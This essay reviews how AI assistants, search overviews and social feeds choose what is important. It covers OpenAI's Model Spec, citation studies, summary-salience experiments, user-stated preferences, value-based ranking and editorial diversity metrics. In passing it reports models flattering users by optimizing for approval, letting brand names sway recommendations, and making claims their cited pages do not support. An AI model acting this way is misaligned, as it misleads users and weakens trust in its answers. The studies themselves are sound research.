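In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people to choose and act for themselves, and take care over their work and those it affects. OpenAI said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because more capable models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. It also removed most of the detailed style rules. OpenAI describes the first value as "understanding and helping people pursue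 what matters to them", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

This makes importance to the user an explicit aim, which the Spec distinguishes from the user's approval. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. Its example is an angry email that the writer might later regret sending. The model may point this out and help the writer think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will conclude as a decision she has already made. The same guidance would presumably apply to Frankfurt's reluctant addict.

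The Spec treats slanted answers similarly. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not supply one merely because it predicts they would like it. A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would tend to teach the model to do this.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers the new Spec broadly similar to the old one and solid overall. His main complaint is that in many of the new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't show the model what to do when principles conflict, as the five values often do. He also objects that OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious as if they were matters of style.

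The complaint about examples is serious, because a written value affects a model only through training, and training requires someone to decide whether a given answer honours the value. A judge applying "care" might approve of an answer that spares the letter-writer's feelings by being less frank, while a judge applying "honesty" might not. Written values give judges criteria, which bare preferences do not, but judges still have to make the hard comparisons. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and says it is exploring new ways to train them on it.

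### How a generated answer selects

When an AI assistant answers from the web, it makes several selections that the user mostly doesn't see. It turns the question into search queries, retrieves pages, chooses which to use, and decides what to include from them. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) observed the first steps by sending 651 questions about home internet service to small models from OpenAI and Google 13 times and recording what the models searched for and cited.

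OpenAI's model split each question into about four queries, consulted 26 pages on average, and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. It cited only pages its search had retrieved, just as a feed shows only items its system has retrieved. How often and how high the search ranked a page explained 32% of the variation in citations among pages of the same website over 90 days, while fourteen features of the pages themselves, including length, headings and how well the text matched the questions, explained 2.8%.

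Retrievers' biases therefore carry over into the answers, and the model's own memory also affects the search. When the model would have recommended a brand for the question without searching, it put that brand into its queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% when it wouldn't have. In 46% of the cases where it named a brand the user hadn't mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand.

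Chen and Koudas then tested the writing step on its own, with fixed sources and no searching. The OpenAI model cited the same page in 60% of answers when it came first among eight and in 43% when it came last. Google's model showed no such effect. They also gave the models descriptions of five products with and without the brand names. The OpenAI model put the cable company Spectrum in its top three 33 percentage points less often when the names were visible, although the facts were identical. When they told the model that they had assigned the names at random, the same description still reached the top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another.

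A person choosing a broadband provider might reasonably use a company's reputation as evidence. But reputation should have no influence when the names are random, so at least part of this effect was learned in training. The experiments asked small, cheap models commercial questions through programming interfaces instead of the consumer apps, and larger models may behave differently.

### What a model keeps when space is short

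The last selection, deciding what to include, is the purest case of a model judging importance, because only the length of the answer limits it. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, studied this by asking models for shorter and shorter summaries. They reasoned that a model forced to cut will first drop what it treats as least important.

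The study tested 13 language models on 200 medical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. Only models that could handle long texts summarized the meetings. Each model summarized its texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length.

To measure what survived, the researchers drew up between 10 and 21 questions for each kind of text, such as which condition a trial treated. They took the answer to each question from the full document, broke it into separate claims, and used another model to check which of the claims the summary supported:

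score for a question = claims the summary supports / all claims in the full answer

If the full answer contains six claims and the summary supports three of them, the score is 0.5. The model treats the answer to a question as important if the question keeps a high score in very short summaries.

The models prioritized information in a clear order. Even ten-word summaries included the focus of a trial and the condition it treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. This order didn't simply reflect how often the abstracts reported each kind of information. For example, only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts consistently included some information about them.

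Each model was also very consistent, with an average correlation of 0.98 between its scores for the questions in different runs. Summaries made of randomly chosen text reached 0.92, presumably because some answers take up more of a document than others, so the models' figure is less impressive than it sounds. A stricter test compared the individual claims that a model kept in different runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.80 on medical trials and about 0.75 on the other texts.

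Trienes and colleagues then asked the models how important each question was, on a scale from one to five. On average, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with what the same models kept in their summaries. The correlation was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.56, and lowest for OLMo, a small open model, at 0.12. A user who asks an assistant what it considers important in a report may therefore get an answer that doesn't match what it keeps in a summary.

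For comparison, 18 experts, including three physicians, rated the same questions. The models' summaries had an average correlation of 0.24 with the experts' ratings, barely above the 0.22 for randomly chosen text. The models' own ratings correlated slightly better, at 0.32. All three physicians gave a trial's statistical results the top rating of five, and one said that reporting without them was lacking. The models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5 for those results. In astrophysics, the summaries implied a rating of 4.6 for a study's broader context, while the experts rated it 2.4, and some remarked that an expert would already know it.

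The experts often disagreed among themselves, which limits what this shows about the models' failings. The average correlation between two experts was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for medical trials, but 0.26 for computational linguistics and 0.16 for astrophysics. No model could match all the astrophysicists at once. Still, the models' match with people was weak even for meetings and trials, where experts agreed more. The experts also rated questions in general and wrote no summaries, and people may not follow their own ratings when they write summaries.

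All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the assistants people use now. The stronger models' ratings of importance were closer to people's, with GPT-4o reaching 0.53, but their summaries matched the experts' ratings no better than the weaker models' summaries did. The correlation was 0.25 for GPT-4o's summaries and 0.26 for those of the much weaker OLMo.

### Which sources AI search cites

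The choice of sources in a generated answer also affects how much exposure websites get. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers compared the links in these overviews with the ordinary links on the first page of results.

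| | AI Overviews | First page |
|---|---|---|
| Share of links going to the 5 most common sites | 20% | 47% |
| Share going to the 100 most common sites | 57% | 72% |
| Share going to social media, video and forum sites | 14% | 50% |
| Average credibility of scored sites (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.61 |

By these figures, AI Overviews spread their links more widely than ordinary results and cite more credible sites. But readers look mostly at the top of a list, and when Xu and colleagues compared the overviews with only the first three links, the links were slightly more credible, scoring 0.75 against 0.74 for the overviews. The first link alone scored higher still. Of the domains the overviews cited, 29.8% appeared nowhere on the first page of results.

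Google sets its highest standards for the sources its raters favour when the subject is health, and the evidence on that subject is less favourable to AI Overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that overviews on medical questions cited commercial health publishers more often than these appeared in the top five ordinary results, and academic health systems and government services less often. This suggests that the sources for overviews are selected by a different standard of authority from the one used in the ordinary ranking. It doesn't show that the answers were worse, since a commercial publisher can employ good doctors.

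How concentrated citations are varies a lot between companies and subjects. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that 20 news outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% for Google's and 28.5% for Perplexity's. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most, Google's the Indiatimes site, and Perplexity's the BBC. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of all citations, while 59% of sites were cited only once. Wikipedia was cited most, and government sites were well represented in the top 25, which included very few news outlets.

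Allaham and Diakopoulos found that about 16% of the cited pages whose text they could check were probably AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true share may be higher, because their detector missed about 31% of the articles in a test set from sites known for AI-written news. AI-generated pages can be good, but an assistant that cites them relies partly on other models to select what to include, which makes it harder to trace an item to a person who thought it mattered.

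Similar answers can direct readers to very different sources. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that, on average, only 18% of the sources returned for a query by AI Overviews or ordinary Google results appeared in both. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reviewed earlier audits and reported that the generative systems also favoured content that Google owns. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared overviews from the Chinese search engine Baidu with Google's in Chinese and English. The answers were fairly close in meaning, with typical cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.81, but no two of the three systems shared more than 3.4% of the websites they cited. Sources can also vary within the same system. In Chen and Koudas's tests, the pages that OpenAI's model cited for the same question on the same day overlapped by only 15%, and *If I Had to Buy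 Just ONE* (2026) found that the sources for product recommendations changed between repeated requests.

A website owner who loses a citation may therefore have lost it to chance. The beekeeper sees only one answer and cannot know that another run would have used other pages. She could check the answer against its sources. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews, mostly because none of the pages mentioned the claim. The figure could be as low as 5.3%, since the researchers did not read the social media and video pages that some overviews cited. But people clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages that showed one, according to a 2025 study that *User First Intelligence* cites, so few people find out what the answer left out of its sources.

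## The view that users should state what matters to them

Paid raters and reward models stand in for the people who will read a page or an answer, but designers can also ask those people directly. Some designers ask users about single items and train a model on the replies, some let users instruct a feed in plain language, and some rank posts by values that users say they hold. Defenders of these methods think that when a person's stated preferences conflict with her clicks, the system should usually follow the stated preferences.

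### The authority of a considered judgement

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness and who spends two weeks reading everything about it. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed may keep bringing the illness back. The man awaiting knee surgery was a good case for counting clicks because his clicks revealed a concern he might not have mentioned. Trattner's reader is more like that man a month later, when the old clicks no longer reflect a concern and a single sentence could correct them.

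Users can also state their reasons, which clicks don't record. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, notes that people finish a video because they enjoy it, find it frightening, or want to check whether it is true.

The main argument for this view is that users have the authority to decide which of their desires a recommender should serve. A man who has given up drinking may still tap on a whisky review late at night. If he has also asked to see no more of them, he has already considered the conflict between the two desires and taken a side. A company that shows him more because he tapped is overruling his decision, even though it is following his behaviour.

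This view uses the anti-paternalist defence of engagement ranking as an argument against it. An editor who demotes celebrity gossip puts her judgement above the reader's, whereas a system that demotes it at the reader's request follows the reader's own judgement. Ranking by engagement also leaves more decisions to the company, such as how many likes a reply is worth.

The argument only works if users think before they answer. Rating a video on a five-point scale may be as reflexive as liking it, and most of what platforms have learned by asking users comes from ratings of that kind.

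### Surveys on single items

Platforms can't ask every user about every post, so they survey a sample, train a model to predict the answers, and use the predictions for everyone.

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) modelled the value of a post to a user as a hidden quantity, with clicks, likes and replies as imperfect signs of it. They used a rare action with a clear meaning, a tap on Twitter's "See less often", as the reference point for value, then estimated from the data how strongly each of the other actions indicated it. Designers who use this method must define value before they set any weights.

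In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues argued that platforms were neglecting signals, including surveys, that could improve results for both the companies and society. The paper was based on a one-day workshop with experts from industry and academia.

Meta has since tested a new survey question in a working recommender. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They asked other users either whether the video was worth their time or how well it matched their interests. Answers to the new question correlated at 0.63 with answers to the first of these questions and 0.58 with answers to the second.

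The researchers then predicted whether each person would come back to watch videos the next day. A model using past behaviour, demographics and details of the video was right 78% of the time. Adding the new question raised this to 83%, while neither rival question made a significant difference. Among people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%, and an answer of "very likely" predicted return better than any like, share or comment.

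Cunningham said that answers to most survey questions correlate closely with engagement, whereas Bakhshi and colleagues describe the answers to their own questions as largely independent of it. The two claims may be compatible. Bakhshi and colleagues infer independence because the mutual information between the answers and each type of engagement was below 0.15. For two normally distributed quantities, mutual information of 0.15 nats corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

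To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a second model to estimate p, the probability that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. They left neutral answers out of the training. The estimate changes a video's score only when it is fairly high or fairly low:

if p > 0.76: new score = old score + α

if p < 0.38: new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p)

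The engineers tune the settings α and β. A video at 0.77 gets the same boost as one at 0.99, but a video at 0.10 loses 3.5 times as much as one at 0.30. The team set the upper threshold so that 80% of boosts would be correct, and the lower one so that 60% of demotions would be correct. At that rate, about four in ten demotions lower a video the user would have been glad to come back for.

The team compared the new ranking with the old one for 14 days.

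| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% |
| Like rate | +0.17% |
| Skip rate | −0.19% |
| Reported content | −1.36% |
| Negative feedback | −1.53% |
| "Not interested" taps | −2.6% |

Bakhshi and colleagues call these changes percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but only a percentage makes sense for sessions per user. That gain is about one extra session in 3,300, with a margin of error nearly as large as the gain. Complaints fell by much more, which is better evidence that users were happier. But the model that estimates p uses negative feedback as an input, so complaints might have fallen somewhat even without a survey. The researchers accept that two weeks is too short to show whether users benefit in the longer run.

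A more basic doubt is whether the survey question measures what users value. Cunningham described platforms choosing the survey wording whose answers best match the company's own measures. Bakhshi and colleagues openly do something similar, starting from retention and working back to a question that would predict it. A company that chose among their three questions by how well each predicted retention would keep the one about coming back and drop the one about whether the video was worth the user's time. But someone who watches clips until two in the morning could truthfully answer that she is "very likely" to come back while wishing she weren't, so her answer would predict her behaviour without showing that she endorses it.

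Surveying some users about what matters to them does little for the autonomy of those who never see the survey. A model trained on other people's answers estimates what they would say, based mostly on predictions of what each of these users will like, share or skip.

### Controls in plain language

Controls let users state their preferences directly. Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in October 2022, according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". According to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023), choosing "Show more" on a short video would raise the ranking score of that video and similar ones only temporarily.

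Facebook's Your Algorithm tool lists the topics Facebook has inferred from a person's activity and lets them add or remove some. On 13 October 2026, Facebook also began letting users tell a chatbot in their own words what they want to see, and their feed and short videos respond at once, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). After a user taps "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked. Instagram has a similar tool, which has covered its feed, short videos and Explore page together since June, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*.

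In plain language, users can make requests that they can't express with buttons. Trattner gives the example of a user who wants to keep a local newspaper in her feed but see fewer disaster videos. If she taps "not interested" on the newspaper's report of a flood, the system might show her less from the newspaper, less about floods or less coverage in that style, and she can't say which she meant.

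But Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, and Trattner asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does next. Suppose the man who gave up drinking asks for no more whisky reviews. His history adds 5 points to their score and his instruction subtracts 8, but the instruction's effect halves every week. The reviews start at −3. A week later they are at +1 and back in his feed, though he has not watched any. If he gives in one evening and watches two reviews, a system that learns from viewing will bring them back sooner.

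Meta hasn't published a rule like this one, but the effects of some of its controls are temporary. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that topics a user adds get extra weight only for a limited period. A reasonable case for this is that instructions go out of date, just as clicks do. A woman who asks for marathon training tips in March may not want them after the race in May, and she probably won't remember to cancel the request.

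Trattner proposes letting users decide how a system treats a topic. The system should offer separate options for seeing less of it, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A pause or exclusion should last as long as the user was told it would, even if she reads a related article in the meantime. A "show less" request can adapt to her behaviour, provided that the platform explains this. The platform should also tell her what she will see instead. European law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but this is a blunter remedy because it doesn't use any of her inferred interests, even those she wanted to keep.

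This seems right for removals, where following an instruction for too long does little harm. If the man changes his mind about whisky, he can still search for it. It is less convincing for additions, where an instruction that never expires could fill a feed with marathon tips for years.

The most practical objection is that few people will use these controls. Engineers at Meta (2022) wrote that the "Show more" and "Show less" buttons gave them fewer data points than likes, which supply billions of examples. Typing a sentence is easier than searching through menus, so the new controls may do better. But people who never open them still get a feed based on their behaviour, and Trattner accepts that they need safe defaults, which better controls can't replace. The argument from authority doesn't help to choose those defaults, because these people haven't stated a judgement to respect.

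### Ranking by declared values

Requests about topics leave out much of what people care about. A user may want posts that show kindness, whatever their subject. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a feed that people rank by such values. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, which include caring, tradition, achievement, pleasure and tolerance. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that tend to go together side by side and values that tend to conflict on opposite sides.

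A language model, GPT-4o, first rates how strongly each post supports each of the 19 values, from 0 to 6, using the post's text, images and links and definitions of the values. The researchers checked these ratings on 4,562 posts that at least four people had also rated. The model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single person's ratings typically differed from the average of the others by 1.07 points. The model did worse than people on three values, including pleasure and achievement, but by no more than 0.21 points.

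The user then gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system adds up the results:

score of a post = Σ weight of value × the post's rating on that value

Suppose a woman gives caring a weight of 1, tradition 0.25 and achievement −0.5. A post about neighbours cooking for a sick family, which also mentions an award they won, is rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement. A post about a village choir is rated 6 for tradition and 1 for caring, and a colleague's promotion announcement is rated 6 for achievement.

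neighbours: 1 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4

choir: 0.25 × 6 + 1 × 1 = 2.5

promotion: −0.5 × 6 = −3

The system sorts the posts by these scores and keeps the platform's order for ties. The formula has no term for whether a post is useful, new or true, so a useful notice that the library will close early on Friday might score 0 on every value and rank below the choir post. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that engagement could be added as another weighted term. They left it out because X had already selected every post they ranked.

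An experiment in March 2025 tested whether people could recognize a feed ranked by a single value. 141 American users of X installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" feeds, and filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. Each then compared two unlabelled feeds, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that had scored high on their questionnaire, and chose the one with more content reflecting that value. Each feed showed the top 20 posts from a pool of about 270. Over four rounds, each with a different value, people chose correctly 76.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

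The rate was 89.7% for caring, 62.0% for freedom to determine one's own actions, and 47.1% for avoiding upsetting or harming others. The last rate is no better than chance, though only 17 people were tested on that value.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could change up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19. People who changed exactly one slider later recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed more recognized theirs 61.5% of the time. If everyone who couldn't tell the feeds apart was guessing, people could tell in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with several. The drop is less certain than it looks, because the comparison of one slider with several was exploratory, and the analysis planned in advance found no significant decline as the number of sliders rose. Recognition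 also didn't keep falling among people who changed more than one slider.

For the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the researchers compared the new order of posts with X's. The average rank correlation was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Ignoring ties, this means that about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order in both feeds, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

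Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. The near-zero correlation can't establish that by itself. Sorting the same posts by length might also give a correlation near zero, and that wouldn't show that users want longer posts. People's slider choices are better evidence. In X's order, values with a personal focus, above all pleasure and novelty, were much more prominent than those with a social focus. Re-ranking raised the prominence of concern for others and for nature by 4.47 points on the researchers' measure, compared with 1.27 for success, power, wealth and reputation.

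### An idealized self, and a narrower feed

Those sliders may describe who the participants would like to be rather than who they are. Someone who turns up equality and turns down pleasure may be bored with the feed within days. The experiments can't rule this out, because each participant took part in only one session, and the main test was whether people recognized their feeds, not whether they liked them or would keep reading them.

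People may idealize their stated preferences in two ways, which need different responses. A person may exaggerate to look good, which is a reason to distrust the statement. This is less likely with private sliders than on Threads, Meta's text-based network, where Trattner notes that people can address the algorithm in a public post. Or she may sincerely want to read about climate policy but keep failing to. On Frankfurt's account, that failure doesn't show that her stated wish is false, any more than a relapse shows that an addict never wanted to quit. A feed that stopped showing her climate policy after three skipped posts would reinforce the habit she is trying to change. But if she has skipped such posts for six months, the platform has good reason to ask whether she still wants them.

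People's slider settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their questionnaire answers, so what many of them wanted to see on X differed from what they value in life. A devout woman, for example, may not want more tradition in her feed because she gets enough of it at church.

Stated choices can also narrow a feed. An audit of Twitter tested how ranking by stated preference affects the mix of political posts, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues later acknowledged that people might end up seeing only posts that reinforce their views. Their labels could make this worse, because a post that attacks a value gets a 0 for it, the same score as an unrelated post. A user who sets tradition to −1 therefore pushes down posts that defend tradition but not posts that ridicule it, and may end up hearing only from its critics without having asked for that.

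Defenders of stated preferences can reply that ranking by clicks also narrows feeds, and that a person who narrows her own feed at least knows she has done it and can undo it. This is a good answer for someone who mutes football, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues don't think it settles the matter. They suggest limiting how far a user can move a value's prominence from what is usual among other users, or mixing in posts that express opposing values but are still widely appreciated. Either measure would override some of what users ask for, which is hard to justify unless what one person reads also matters to other people.

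## The view that ranking should serve the public

People who think ranking should serve the public begin with the idea that what one person reads matters to others. If only residents who enjoy news about pipes see a notice about lead in the town's water, the rest will go on giving the water to their children. The few who know will also struggle to get the pipes replaced, because a council can easily ignore a small group. So on this view, the reason to show a resident the notice doesn't depend on whether she clicks on such news or has asked for it.

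In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people need to find one another before they can hold the powerful to account, and that platforms largely determine whether they do. People need to know that others have seen the same information, as well as being well informed themselves. A personalized feed could show every resident news of lead contamination, but on different days, leaving each of them thinking that nobody else was worried.

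### Attention as a matter of justice

Lazar thinks platforms cannot avoid intervening in what people see. A state can leave people to say what they like, but a platform has to show some posts before others. He compares platforms to an authority that picks the language a whole community will speak and can revise it at any time. Telling that authority not to interfere would give it no guidance.

Attention is also scarce, and Lazar treats dividing a scarce good among moral equals as a question of justice. Speakers should have a fair opportunity to reach an audience, much as John Rawls thought applicants should have a fair opportunity to get a job. Audiences have interests in knowledge, entertainment and acting together, and platforms should take special care not to serve marginalized groups worse than others. When speakers' and audiences' interests conflict, Lazar would trade them off against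 each other.

On this account, a chronological feed has the advantage that nobody at the company judges one person's post better than another's. But users have to do all the filtering themselves, and the platform can no longer use the feed to draw many people's attention to the same abuse. Lazar also rejects simply giving users what they prefer, partly because platforms help form those preferences.

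In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Schuster and Lazar (2024) add that individuals have duties of attention. A babysitter who stares at her phone all evening is negligent even if the child sleeps soundly throughout. Similarly, they argue, Americans plausibly owed it to each other to pay attention to the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Someone who scrolled past indifferently failed in that duty, and so did someone who followed every minute hoping that the attackers would win. A feed can influence what people look at much more than it can influence their reasons for looking.

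Schuster and Lazar also think that paying attention well is a skill that takes practice, and that people may lose it if a recommender always chooses for them. This applies to public-interest feeds too. A resident who sees the lead notice because an editor pinned it to the top gets no practice in spotting such notices herself, though that is a poor reason to leave the notice out.

### Editorial judgement

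Newspaper editors decided what the public should know long before feeds existed. In 1965 Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge studied how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed twelve factors that make an event likely to become news, including its scale, unexpectedness and negativity, and the involvement of powerful countries or people. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill published an updated list of fifteen news values in 2017. They kept bad news, surprise, magnitude and the power elite, and added "shareability", meaning how likely people are to share a story on social media.

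Michael DeVito drew up a comparable list for Facebook's News Feed in 2017, using company documents such as patents and press releases. He found nine values, of which a user's relationships with friends came first. The others included the interests she had stated, her past engagement, the age of a post and Facebook's own priorities. Most of the journalists' values describe the event, while most of Facebook's describe the user and her connections. The lead notice does well on the journalists' list because it is bad news that affects thousands of people. How well it does on Facebook's list depends a lot on whether one of her friends posts it.

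News values describe what newspapers select, though, not what they should select. A famine in a poor country involving nobody famous scores low on several of the factors identified by Galtung and Ruge, who wanted journalists to counteract that pattern. The news value of shareability also suggests that editors have started to choose stories partly by predicted engagement. Putting editors in charge of a feed therefore doesn't guarantee that it will serve the public.

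Public broadcasters have an explicit duty to the public, but they find it hard to express that duty in numbers. Sweden's public broadcaster uses its editors' ratings of each story, but engagement dominated recommendations even at the BBC, according to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's report on a 2020 workshop. Journalists have also struggled to agree on standards for engineers to follow. One panel reviewed 100 articles that had appeared in the top five of a local feed for Des Moines, Iowa, and found that four outlets supplied 85 of them. The panel wanted more outlets in the feed but didn't say how many would be enough.

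### Giving the formula an editor's target

Once editors have settled on a number, engineers can build it into a recommender. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, describe a method called NAILS, which they tested on data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. Ekstra Bladet is a commercial paper, but a public broadcaster could use the same method. The editors decide what share of recommendations each category should have. The system estimates each category's current share across all readers and adjusts every article's score:

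new score = predicted probability that the reader chooses the article × (target share of its category / current share)

It then rescales each reader's scores so they add up to 100%. In this invented example, each category has one article, and the editors want to double the share of politics.

| Category | Current share | Target share | Multiplier | Reader 1, before and after | Reader 2, before and after |
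|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 50% → 37.5% | 80% → 74% |
| Celebrities | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 30% → 22.5% | 15% → 14% |
| Politics | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20% → 40% | 5% → 12% |

Politics moves from last to first for Reader 1, who had some interest in it, but stays last for Reader 2. Another setting lets the editors blend the old and new scores, so they can choose how much of the correction to apply.

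Kruse and colleagues tried two targets. One was the mix of categories among the articles available for recommendation, which they took as a sign of what the editors intended. The other gave every category an equal share. Moving towards the editors' mix made the system slightly better at predicting clicks, while moving towards equal shares generally made it worse. The first result is encouraging, but editors probably choose articles with their readers' tastes in mind, so their mix may have differed little from what readers already wanted.

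Across all readers combined, the method's top-ten lists matched the editors' mix well, but individual lists did not. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the average reader's distance from the editors' mix fell only from 3.80 to 3.42, whereas an older method that corrects each list separately reduced it to 0.50. A newspaper could therefore reach its target for politics while showing many readers hardly any political news. That may be acceptable for finding political reporting an audience, but it is not enough to inform the electorate.

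Categories are also a crude way to express editorial judgement, since an investigation of a minister and a trivial story about the same minister may both count as politics. The tests used past records, so they don't show whether people would read the articles that the method moved up.

### Diversity as a democratic aim

A ranker that scores articles one at a time can fill all ten places in a feed with stories about Donald Trump, even if each is worth reading on its own. Partnership on AI therefore recommends ranking whole feeds. Engineers usually try to fix such lists by making the items less similar, but a list with a recipe, a match report and a party leader's speech is varied and still contains only one political view.

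Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, argues that the right kind of diversity depends on what democracy requires of citizens. Under the liberal model, citizens need to do little beyond casting an informed vote. They may fill their feeds with cat videos if they choose to, as long as the press acts as a "burglar alarm" and warns them of acute problems. Even a filter bubble can be useful under this model, because it may help experts deepen their knowledge.

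Under the participatory model, citizens should take an active part in politics, so a recommender might nudge a sports fan towards political news. Under the deliberative model, they should weigh opposing arguments, so a recommender would use what it knows about a reader's opinions to find articles that challenge those opinions, the reverse of most personalization. The critical model gives priority to marginalized voices, including angry ones.

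*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) turned these models into five measures. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) put the measures on a common scale and summarized what each model calls for. A dash means the model sets no expectation.

| Model | Topics match the reader's past reading | Readers see different stories | Emotional writing | Share of space for each political viewpoint | Minority voices |
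|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Participatory | No | No | Some | In line with its prominence | Some |
| Deliberative | – | No | Little | Equal | – |
| Critical | – | – | A lot | The reverse of its prominence | Many |

*RADio* measures how far the mix in a list, Q, is from a reference mix, P. If M is the average of the two and H(P) = −Σ p × log₂ p, the distance is

distance = √( H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2 )

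The measure is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. An article at rank r is weighted by 1/r, so lower positions count for less.

Even the order of three articles can separate the models. Suppose 60% of the day's political articles are about party A, 30% are about party B and 10% are about party C, and a feed shows one article about each. The participatory target is 60/30/10, and the deliberative target is a third each. The critical target, if the shares are inverted, is about 11/22/67. Showing the articles in the order A, B, C gives the parties 55%, 27% and 18% of the weight. The distances from each target are as follows.

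| Order of the articles | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| C, B, A | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Given the same articles, the participatory editor should put A first and the critical editor should put C first. The deliberative editor can't get equal shares from any single order, but she can get them by showing different orders to different readers. The liberal editor has no target here and can leave the order to each reader's tastes.

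Vrijenhoek and colleagues applied the measures to six recommenders, using data from MSN News. Four were neural networks trained to predict clicks, one showed the most popular articles and one chose at random. The neural networks' lists differed greatly from reader to reader, scoring between 0.88 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 means no stories in common. Large differences count against a recommender under the participatory and deliberative models, in which citizens should share an agenda. But the recommender that showed the most popular articles also scored 0.89, so much of the difference probably arose because people visited on different days over six weeks.

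Some of the measures are still too crude to rely on heavily. To find minority voices, the researchers counted people named in an article who had no Wikipedia page. This method would count an unknown banker as a minority voice but not a famous campaigner for disabled people. *Recommenders with a mission* also concedes that counting mentions does not distinguish people who speak in the article from those whom others describe, perhaps unflatteringly.

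### Approval across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree, so nobody has to decide on the right mix in advance. It aims to build "mutual understanding and trust across divides", a phrase quoted in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). The paper's project used bridging to find statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could accept.

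The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly called Birdwatch. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes as helpful or not, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula that predicts each rating:

rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + rater viewpoint × note viewpoint

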